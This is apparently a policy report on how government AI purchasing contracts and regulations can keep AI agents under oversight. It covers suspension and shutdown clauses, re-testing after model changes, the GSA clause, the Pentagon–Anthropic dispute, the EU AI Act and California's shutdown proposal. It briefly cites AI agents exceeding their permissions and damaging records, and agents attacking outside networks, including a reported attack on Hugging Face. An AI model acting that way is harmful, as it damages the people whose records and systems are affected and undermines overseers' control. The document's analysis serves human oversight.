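A weaker solution is an attestation, in which the developer certifies its own practices. The draft federal clause would accept either an attestation or a flow-down, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. An attestation is probably good enough when customers would quickly notice a false claim, such as one about how much warning the developer gives before retiring a model. It is poor evidence that a model stays within its authorized scope.

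States could do better by negotiating centrally. A state purchasing office could sign one short agreement with each large developer, and every agency's contract could refer to it. The developer would negotiate only once, and the agencies' combined business would make that worthwhile.

Standard terms can also be introduced again after everyone has signed, for example if an employee has to click "I agree" when first opening the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, makes terms that the seller tries to impose this way unenforceable. This rule is worth copying, but it may not cover terms in the developer's name, because the developer hasn't signed the contract, so the flow-down agreement should include the same rule.

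### Suspension, termination and the next supplier

A supervisor who stops the agent shouldn't have to wonder whether the agency has just broken its contract. The right to suspend must therefore cover stops that turn out to be mistaken:

> *Suspension.* The Agency may suspend all or part of the System without prior notice if it reasonably believes that the System has exceeded its permissions, that a stop control has failed, or that a required report or test is missing. On request, the Seller shall end the Agency's service within 15 minutes. The Agency owes no fee for the suspended period unless it later finds that the System and the Seller were not at fault. A suspension made in good faith is not a breach, even if the concern proves mistaken. Service resumes only with the Agency's written consent.

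The rule on fees is a compromise between never paying during a suspension, which would lead sellers to charge more to cover false alarms, and always paying, which would give them less reason to find the fault quickly. The fee is about $2,080 per working day, so the agency can afford to pay for a few mistaken stops.

The agency usually gives the seller time to correct the problem, often 30 days, before terminating the contract. The agent should stay suspended during that time, because it would otherwise process another month's claims with a known fault. The contract should allow immediate termination if the seller hides a failed test or secretly changes the model, since the agency can no longer rely on what the seller reports.

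The agency then needs the seller's help to change suppliers. The seller should export the claims data, the logs and the agent's written instructions in a common format, answer the next supplier's questions for 90 days, and delete its own copies afterwards. If the agent is safe to run, it can keep running at the same price during those 90 days. If the agency ended the contract over safety, it has to use the fallback process instead. The agency should also own the test claims and the evaluator's test programs so that it can test the next supplier's agent much sooner.

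### Which remedies a small agency can use

| Remedy | What the agency needs | Main weakness | Practical for a small agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | A missed duty that the contract ties to payment | Has little effect if the sum is small | Yes |
| Suspension | A reasonable belief that something is wrong | Requires a working fallback process | Yes |
| Termination | A serious or uncorrected breach | A new purchase can take months | Only with a fallback or second supplier |
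| Exclusion from bidding | A formal decision, usually by a central office | Slow, and leaves fewer bidders | Rarely, though it can report the seller |
| False-claims liability | Proof that the seller knowingly made a false claim for payment | Takes government lawyers and often years | Rarely, though it can keep the evidence |

Withholding payment works only if the seller loses more than it would spend on meeting the duty. If the seller skips a $60,000 re-test and the agency withholds 10% of each monthly payment, it would take more than 14 months for the seller to lose as much as it saved. If the agency withholds the whole payment, that happens in the second month. Many states require agencies to pay invoices promptly, so the contract should state that no payment is due until the report arrives.

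Exclusion is a much bigger threat, but the agency rarely has the power to impose it, and the new grounds that California sought in March 2026 also depend on a court's finding. A small agency can still keep a written record of the seller's failures and send it to the state's central purchasing office. Other agencies could then consider the record when they compare bids.

False-claims laws penalise companies that knowingly submit false claims for public money, and some let the government recover three times its loss. An agency can make such a case easier to prove by requiring each invoice to include a signed statement that the agent ran only on the Tested Version. But if the agency keeps paying without a required report, it weakens any later case over that report. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which concerned the federal False Claims Act, the Supreme Court said that if the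 government pays a claim in full while knowing that the company has violated a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

For most small agencies, withholding payment and suspension matter most, because staff can use both immediately without going to court. Refusing to renew is also easy if the contract does not renew automatically. The Digital Transformation Agency's template includes optional wording that rules out automatic renewal of cloud services.

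### The European Commission's clauses as a worked text

The European Commission's contract clauses are the most complete public model for these duties, although they are a working document and not the Commission's official position. Cities attach them to an ordinary contract. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. High-risk AI is a category in the EU's AI Act that includes systems for deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

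A European benefits agency would gain the right to have the supplier test the agent in the agency's own environment, against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Staff would have a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". The supplier would keep the logs and hand them over at the end of the contract, but real-time access to them is optional. The agency should choose that option, because most of its alarms depend on the logs.

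The audit terms are particularly good. The agency may order an audit once a year or after any "Substantial Modification", and may use an independent auditor. It pays the auditor, and compensates the supplier with a reasonable fee, unless the audit finds that the supplier has failed in its duties. The agency may publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't correct the defects by the agency's deadline, it is automatically in default.

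The clauses protect the agency less well when the developer replaces the model. A Substantial Modification requires a new conformity assessment, but the supplier does the assessment itself, mostly by checking its own documents and procedures. The supplier could also deny that a Substantial Modification has taken place. The definition covers a change only if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the supplier did not plan for it in its first assessment. Nobody can be sure whether a new model complies without testing it. The duty to reassess also applies only to modifications "by the Supplier", and here the developer made the change.

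If the agency had used its annual audit in January and the developer replaced the model on 1 February, a supplier that took this position could delay the next audit until the following January. By then, the agent would have handled 528,000 claims. The supplier would still have to keep the system compliant and correct any defects it knew about, but it would be judging its own work. The agency can prevent this delay by adding a list of changes like the one above and stating that each counts as a Substantial Modification, whoever makes it.

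Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clause on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is "an empty shell" because it leaves the requirements to annexes that are blank or almost blank. He expects that most public buyers will lack the skill to complete the annexes and will accept whatever suppliers propose. The few who could complete them, he argues, hardly need model clauses. He also points out that the 2023 light version had no default terms on audits or corrective action.

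Sanchez-Graells is right about the annexes. The benefits agency would have to write in its own pass mark (no serious error in 3,000 test claims) and time limit for a stop (one minute). But in arguing that skilled buyers gain little, he overlooks the other buyers who could copy their work. One well-staffed city could publish completed annexes for a benefits agent, and smaller cities could adapt them. He himself calls for a library of such options.

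### How purchases escape the conditions

Even well-written clauses protect only the purchases that include them. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities without a formal solicitation, and their study gives the best picture of how often this happens in American cities. They interviewed 19 employees from seven of the eight cities they invited, recording 23 hours of interviews between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in technology or innovation departments.

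This conclusion rests on what employees described, because the researchers did not count purchases. They found the cities, most of them large, through personal contacts, and they interviewed no sellers. Smaller cities have fewer specialists, so their controls may well be weaker.

Cheap purchases are the easiest way around the rules because employees can buy without a solicitation below certain price limits. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, though these limits are based on the theory that expensive projects are the risky ones. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT leader in another city said that his department often learned of small purchases only after they had happened. A third city sent anything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central review. A rule based on permissions would work better than one based on price. It would bar any AI system, even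 a free one, from writing to official records or receiving confidential data without a review.

Free pilots need the same rule. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A pilot can also create pressure to buy, because staff get used to the tool before anyone has tested it. The benefits agency could run a pilot on a copy of the case system, with a fixed end date and no right for the seller to turn the pilot into a contract.

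Joint contracts save a city from negotiating, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities that joined one often didn't add terms of their own. Before placing an order, the city should sign a short addendum with the clauses on changes, re-testing and suspension. A seller that refuses may still be worth using for a drafting aid, but not for an agent that changes records.

AI features added to existing software are harder to control because no purchase takes place. Employees told the researchers that some sellers added AI under old contracts and would not let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Few cities could drop their main office software, and several employees described struggling to turn off its AI features. The Federation of American Scientists likewise found that AI arrives through renewals of broader technology contracts,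 and it wants states to require a fact sheet from the seller at each renewal. California's March order did not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts.

Every software contract, even one unrelated to AI, should therefore state that new AI features stay off until the agency turns them on. Agencies can look for such features under existing contracts by reviewing each contract at renewal, running technical scans and asking each department. *AI in City Hall* (2026), a guide for local governments from the law firm Jones Walker, recommends these methods and advises agencies to deal with the important uses they already know about without waiting for a complete inventory.

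Waivers are sometimes necessary, for example when a flood doubles the number of claims. They become a problem when the office that wants the system can approve the waiver and renew it indefinitely. An official outside the project should sign each waiver, give the reason, and set it to expire within 90 days. The waiver should cover only the missing requirement. For example, an agent without an evaluation report can still have a working shutdown control and prepare decisions for staff to approve.

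Finally, a seller may deliver every report without anyone acting on it. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked sellers for performance figures but didn't know which results were acceptable. In some cities, the employees who reviewed AI systems could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the seller had failed to meet the city's standards. But one IT director was able to end a purchase when the seller called basic performance information "proprietary", because city policy required her to review and approve it.

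Jones Walker recommends a named owner with authority to approve, restrict or suspend each use. An owner can get busy or leave the job, so the agency should ensure that the agent stops when oversight lapses. The agent's login to the case system could expire every three months and whenever the model version changes. The owner would renew it only after signing a short note that gives the latest test result, the date of the last drill and any open defects. If nobody has read the reports needed to write the note, the login would expire and claims would go to the fallback process.

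## How national regulation and federal purchasing differ

The benefits agency's contract binds one seller and perhaps one developer. The federal government can put the same clause into many contracts, and a regulator can bind companies that have never sold anything to a government. Federal purchasing terms and regulations can both change what sellers offer states and cities, so officials who write purchasing conditions need to know what those rules already cover. As of 4 December 2026, no US federal statute required an independent evaluation of a frontier model or gave officials a general power to shut down a dangerous one.

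### The White House's rules for federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the general rules in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both place duties on agencies, which must then write contracts that let them comply.

Under M-25-21, an agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and make sure people can intervene. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. A federal version of the benefits agent would almost certainly qualify. But the agency can do the testing itself, and an employee who did not help develop the system can review the impact assessment, so the agency doesn't need an outside evaluator.

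M-25-22 deals largely with contract terms, such as who owns the data and how easily the agency can change suppliers. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order that requires any large language model agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI principles". These models generate text and are the basis of most AI agents.

OMB can replace a memorandum without asking Congress. M-25-21 itself replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was about a year old.

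### From the March draft to the final GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the federal government, wrote the clause that matters most to AI sellers, 552.239-7001. The clause changed greatly between its first draft in March 2026 and the final text in September.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights.

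That exception makes the rule hard to interpret. A developer can make a model refuse requests through training, written instructions, or a filter placed in front of it. GSA probably had instructions and filters in mind, since a developer can remove those for one customer. A model trained to refuse would still have broken the rule as written, even though its developer had no duty to retrain it.

The ban on refusals could have conflicted with a state's safety condition. A system passes the misuse tests described earlier by refusing harmful requests, and many of those refusals come from the developer's own policy. For example, a government may lawfully write an attack on its own network to test its defences, but a developer might not want its model to help anyone write one. A developer selling to both governments could have needed a stricter version for the state and a looser one for the federal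 agency, and an evaluator's report on the stricter version would have been weak evidence about the looser one.

The conflict would not have extended to crimes. If a clerk had asked the benefits agent to approve a claim the clerk knew was false, the agent could have refused under either rule.

The March draft would also have limited sellers to American AI systems and required them to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with rules other than the federal government's. The wording is ambiguous, but a seller that had adapted its agent to Oregon's future standard would apparently have had to report that.

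GSA published a second draft in June after substantial pushback from industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new draft required the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to correct problems before terminating a contract for cause. It also capped what a seller would have to pay for removing the system.

GSA's revised AI clause drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia pointed out that a company that publishes an open model may have no relationship with the government and never see government data, so it could not accept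 duties passed down to it.

Nvidia's objection is the stronger of the two. Palantir can't retrain another company's model, but it can choose which model to offer, negotiate terms with the developer and switch models. If the seller isn't responsible, the government takes on the risk without having made any of those choices. A company that releases a model openly has no comparable choice because anyone can download it.

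GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and could use it in new contracts before it became mandatory on 19 October. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not products in which the model is only incidental. Sellers must pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle government data, so the wording does not seem to cover a publisher that never receives any.

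GSA probably dropped the ban on refusals. Neither Legal 500 nor FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, which reports reactions to the final text, mentions it, and the new title refers to safeguarding data "within Large Language Model" systems, which suggests a narrower purpose. A seller should still check the clause in its own contract.

Other parts of the clause resemble the contract terms in the benefits example:

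- **Changes.** The seller must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a model. If the developer retires a model, the seller must pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.
- **Incidents.** The seller must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours, give daily updates until it is resolved, and preserve evidence for 90 days.
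- **Exit.** The seller must help the government move its data to another service. At the end, it must delete the data and anything it built from them for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

The government also keeps the right to test the models it buys. Under the March draft, it could have run automated tests at any time on the version set up for government users, without disclosing the questions. This is fairly close to an independent evaluation, because the tester neither built nor sells the product and the seller can't prepare for the questions. But the government doesn't have to test, and an agency without technical staff may never do so. Published accounts of the final clause also describe no pass mark that a system must reach before the government puts it into use.

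Critics also dispute what the government would test for. The final text still includes "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop could mean very different things to different people. Such a vague test is a poor model for a state because two honest evaluators could disagree about which answers are ideological. A test for unauthorized changes to claimants' records would be clearer, since an evaluator can count them.

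The government may also suspend its use of a system at any time, according to FedScoop. This legal right does not provide a working cutoff control, so a federal buyer that wants to be able to stop an agent within one minute still has to specify and test one itself.

The clause could reach some state and local purchases. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity that may buy through GSA, and federal law lets states and cities buy information technology from GSA's schedules. A city that buys this way should check whether its order contains the clause and add its own terms on evaluation and shutdown.

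GSA issued the final text as a deviation from its acquisition rules while formal rulemaking continues. This let it act quickly, and it can revise the text about as quickly. Contracts that already contain the clause keep it unless the parties change them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The March draft followed a dispute that Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The government had used its power as a buyer to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. Oregon and California are considering using the same kind of power to obtain more safeguards.

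Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Talks about a wider deployment broke down that September.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's summary of the later court opinion, gives these dates. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its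 systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful military tasks its product will perform. In November, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that many companies in its supply chain develop weapons, so a product they can't use for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael also described the restrictions as covering battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is considerably broader than the two prohibitions at issue in court.

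Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", NDTV Profit reported.

The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a reasonable concern. A customer can't remove a restriction that a developer has trained into a model, and may discover it only when the model refuses in the middle of an operation. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" leaves every limit to the law, which may not yet address what a new system can do. The parties could have ended their contract over this disagreement, but it is harder to see why the Pentagon also had to exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work.

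The courts have ruled differently on the designation because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. One statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that statute, finding that the definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the designation violated the First Amendment, Freedom Bunker reported.

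The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under that law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training restrictions into it. It did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

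The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. It found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's public statements on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and concluded that the word covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

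According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon continued to use Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. That makes the risk look less urgent than Hegseth's determination implied, but it isn't conclusive, because an organization removing a tool from many systems over 180 days will keep using it in some of them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still undecided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,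 predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it, but it does not stop other federal agencies, states or cities from buying Claude.

The ruling matters to states because it might also cover vendor-side stops. National Law Review argues that the government could now designate a software provider as a risk because the provider can push updates or cut off a customer that doesn't pay. A vendor-side stop is the same kind of ability. Oregon might therefore require a developer to be able to cut off the benefits agency's account on request, while the Pentagon treated that ability as a reason to exclude the developer.

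That conflict is possible but not likely. The statute allows the Pentagon to designate a supplier but doesn't require it to, and the Pentagon has long bought online software that the seller could switch off. A developer can also treat its customers differently, for example by letting the Pentagon run a copy on the Pentagon's own computers while keeping the ability to shut the system down for everyone else.

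The exclusion can also affect a state indirectly. Contractors must not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, and it's unclear whether this includes their general office systems. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove the products entirely. If the benefits agency's seller also worked for the Pentagon and its agent ran on Claude, the seller might replace the model for every customer. The agency's clause on changes would then require new tests, even though nothing had gone wrong with the agent.

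Under an order that the State of California (2026) issued in March, the state's chief information security officer reviews federal supply-chain designations. The officer may also review other federal procurement changes that might improperly restrict purchases, and recommend a response. The officer could therefore examine the GSA clause, but a recommendation would affect only California's own purchasing.

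A state in the Pentagon's position would have faced more legal obstacles. The dormant Commerce Clause and preemption limit states but not the federal government, so the Anthropic case depended on procurement statutes and constitutional rights. The Pentagon could exclude a company over its general terms of use if a statute allowed it, but a state that used its purchasing to punish a company could lose in court, as Wisconsin did in *Gould*.

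### Voluntary federal testing

Outside purchasing, the federal government has mostly relied on developers' consent. Under Executive Order 14409, developers choose whether to take part in federal testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Voluntary testing can find faults, and developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them. But a developer can decline, delay or limit the tests. In August, White House officials said that the government would review only closed models for security risks, although this could change as the technology advances, as Will reported from The New York Times. An agency buying a product built on an open model can't rely on such a review, though it may find a CAISI report on the model, such as the one on GLM-5.2.

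The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, but the companies can't be taken to court for ignoring it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. An external auditor is better than none, but if the company selects and pays the auditor, the incentives resemble those of the old system in Gujarat.

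A state can turn some of these promises into contract requirements. The benefits agency could require the seller to supply any CAISI report, or the accord auditor's findings, on the model version the agency is buying. The seller would then have to give the agency a document that the developer was never required to give the White House. If no such report existed, the seller would have to say so in its bid, and the agency could arrange its own evaluation.

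Changes in federal terminology can also cause a small drafting problem. An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Legal 500. A contract that incorporates a federal definition by reference could become harder to interpret, so the agency should describe what the system does in its own words.

The federal government can still act when it cannot get consent, as its June directive on Fable 5 showed. But that directive gave purchasing agencies neither a test report nor advance notice.

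### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a government is the customer. Article 14 requires that AI systems the Act classes as high-risk be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The European Commission's model contract clauses copy this "stop" provision.

A European version of the benefits agent would be high-risk and so would need such a control. The agency using it would also have to assign competent people to oversee the agent, and suspend its use if the agency had reason to think the agent presented a serious risk. The Act sets no time limit for the stop, so a city that wants the agent to lose access within one minute must put that in its contract.

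The Act also doesn't require an outside evaluation of the benefits agent. For most high-risk uses, including this one, the system's provider checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems and products such as medical devices need an outside body to assess their compliance. A European city therefore gains a great deal from adding an independent evaluation to its purchasing conditions, even though binding regulation already covers the system.

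These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. If a city signs a two-year contract today, it will lack the Act's protection for about half the term unless it includes the duties in the contract.

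The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, apply earlier. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may need access to the model's source code. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

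In effect, these powers let a regulator order a vendor to stop its system, but only in the EU market. They also suit a long investigation better than an emergency. The Commission normally asks for information first, and it can order an evaluation when that information is insufficient or when it is investigating risks that could affect the whole EU. If an agent starts damaging records, someone needs to be able to stop it within a minute.

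Fines under the EU AI Act are much larger than any sum in a city's contract. A developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the value of the $1 million benefits contract. A company would lose little by declining that contract, but it can avoid the Act only by giving up the EU market.

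### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties across the US, requiring outside audits and allowing the Secretary of Commerce to order temporary shutdowns. But an audit of catastrophic risks would not measure how often the benefits agency's AI agent rejects valid claims.

Another bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. That department already responds to cyberattacks and other emergencies, but the Commerce Department has more experience testing models because it has CAISI. If Congress created both powers without coordinating them, a developer could receive an order from one department while negotiating with the other. The SAFE AI Act is less developed than either bill. It is still an outline, so nobody can comply with it or enforce it.

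None of these proposals is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. An agency should not leave a safety clause out of a contract just because a federal bill might make it unnecessary. If Congress passes a law that imposes the same duty, the agency can remove the clause later.

### States and cities as regulators

The difference between buying and regulating matters more than the level of government, because states and cities regulate AI too. The Pentagon acted as a buyer when it excluded Anthropic, while California and New York City are considering rules for companies that may never sell them anything.

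California shows the difference most clearly because it is doing both. Its March order applies to companies that want state contracts, while its November report recommends standards for all large developers, including any that refuse state contracts. Under the report's recommendations, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A benefits agency could hardly make such a cap a purchasing condition, because a developer's research on its next model has too little to do with the benefit claims its current model processes.

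Misuse by the public raises the same problem. California cited apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons in the September order behind the report. A state contract can govern only the service the state buys, but a regulator can set rules for the version everyone else uses.

#### The shutdown power in California's proposal

UA.News reports that California's proposal would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and although the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, the model would stay off until a judge intervened.

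Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If one customer's agents were attacking outside networks, officials might first order the developer to close that customer's account. They could then switch off the tools that connect the model to the internet, and stop the whole model only if those measures failed. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

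Accounts differ on whether the developer gets the first chance to act. UA.News describes only the threat and the evidence. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system, and Saxena adds cases in which the developer cannot contain it. The final bill should settle this. Giving the developer the first chance avoids unnecessary orders, but the developer needs a deadline of minutes or hours. Otherwise, it could delay the state by promising a repair.

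Ordering the shutdown before a court hearing is sensible in a true emergency, since an agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare. But a mistaken order could interrupt hospitals, businesses and benefits offices unconnected to the threat before a court reviews it. Requiring compelling evidence and using narrow measures reduce that danger, and a quick hearing after the order would reduce it further.

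Even if California enacts the power, the benefits agency will still need its own way to shut down a faulty agent, because damage to 400 claims falls far short of a catastrophe.

Other parts of the proposal would help buyers more. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. An agency could ask for the results of that demonstration instead of relying on the developer's word. The deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents to the state would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek. But the report would go to the state, not the developer's customers, so the agency's contract would still need its own reporting deadline.

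None of this is in force, and Governor Newsom's 30-day timetable is very tight. California's constitution normally bars legislators from acting on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction. If they introduced a bill when they return on 7 December, they would have to wait until 7 January, after Newsom leaves office. They can waive the wait by a three-quarters vote in each house, and the wait doesn't apply in a special session. A law passed in the regular session would normally take effect only on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure.

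The state can also use existing laws. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public, Newsweek reported. Such a lawsuit can be brought against a company that has no state contract, but it comes after the harm and may take years, so it can't replace a test before use or an emergency stop.

#### New York City's bills

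Bills in New York City would ban the sale of unvalidated AI systems, with fines of up to $25,000. If the city made validation a condition of its own purchases, it would control only what its agencies use. A ban on sales would also protect private customers, who may lack the staff to evaluate a product or the bargaining power to demand a test.

The fine is less than the $41,700 that the benefits agency pays its seller each month, so a large company could treat a single fine as a business expense. The ban is the more serious threat if the city enforces it, since a seller could lose the whole local market. New York's experience with its law on hiring tools suggests that enforcement will be the main difficulty.

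The bills would also have to define validation carefully. If a developer's signed statement were enough, the ban would only enforce self-certification. But sellers might withhold security fixes if every small update needed a full evaluation. The purchasing conditions described earlier avoid this by listing which changes require which tests, but a city would find it much harder to write such a list for every AI product on the market.

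As a regulator, the city would also lose the legal protection it has as a buyer, and a federal law could override its rules. Until the bills pass, its agencies can require validation in their own solicitations.

### The rules side by side

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026. For proposals, the entries describe what would happen if lawmakers adopted them.

| Rule | Who is bound | When | Who evaluates | Who can stop the system | Penalty | How easily the rule is undone |
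|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or city contract clause | The seller, and any developer that signs | During the contract | The evaluator that the contract provides for | The agency; also the seller or developer if they agreed | Withheld payment, suspension or termination | The agency can omit it next time |
| OMB memoranda | Federal agencies | Since April 2025 | The agency | The agency | No direct penalty for sellers | OMB can replace them |
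| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Sellers under covered GSA contracts | Mandatory since 19 October 2026 | The government, if it chooses | The government, for its own use | Contract remedies | GSA can revise it for new contracts |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | The Pentagon and contractors doing its work | Since March 2026; rehearing request pending in November | No safety evaluation involved | The Pentagon, by ending its own and its contractors' use | Loss of Pentagon business | The Pentagon or a court can end it |
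| Federal testing and the White House accord | Developers that agree to take part | Now | CAISI, or an external auditor | The developer | None | A developer can withdraw |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems and organizations that use them | From 2 December 2027 for public benefits | Usually the provider itself | People assigned to oversee it; authorities can order its withdrawal | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for most breaches | Needs new EU legislation |
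| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The developer; the Commission or its experts can check | The Commission, for the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | Needs new EU legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Bill; lapses on 3 January 2027 if not passed | Outside auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily | None unless enacted | Would need a new act of Congress |
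| California's November proposal | Large frontier developers | Not yet law | Licensed independent evaluators | State officials in an emergency, subject to court review | None unless enacted | Would need a new state law |
| New York City's bills | Sellers of AI systems in the city | Not yet law | Depends on how the city defines validation | The city could block sales | Up to $25,000 | Would need a new city law |

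## Whether purchasing conditions change what developers do

A purchase contract binds only the companies that sign it, but supporters of purchasing conditions expect the conditions to have effects far beyond the agencies that set them. California's Executive Order N-5-26 calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that AI companies "can't afford to walk away from" the California market.

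The commentary overstates the state's power because it counts the whole California economy, the fourth largest in the world, while the order covers only sales to the state government. A company that refused to certify anything could still sell to every business and household in California. Governor Kotek was more modest when she announced Oregon's order, saying that oversight "would be strongest and most effective at the federal level", according to Whole Community News.

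### The developer's choice

A developer can meet a government's purchasing condition for all its customers, make a separate version for the government, or give up all the contracts that carry the condition. Let *P* be the yearly profit from those contracts, *G* the yearly cost of meeting the condition for everyone, and *S* the yearly cost of a separate version. The developer meets the condition for everyone if *G* is smaller than both *S* and *P*, makes a separate version if *S* is the smallest of the three, and gives up the contracts if *G* and *S* both exceed *P*.

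Suppose state contracts bring a developer $50 million a year, of which $10 million is profit. The costs in this table are also invented:

| Condition | Cost for all customers (*G*) | Cost for the state alone (*S*) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of the base model | $2 million | $5 million, since the separate model needs its own evaluation | The developer complies for everyone |
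| Cut-off within 15 minutes of a request | $3 million | $200,000 | Only the state gets it |
| A month's pause while training a new model | $58 million | Impossible, since the developer trains the model only once | The developer leaves |

The $58 million assumes that a pause costs 1% of one month's revenue at a developer that takes in $70 billion a year.

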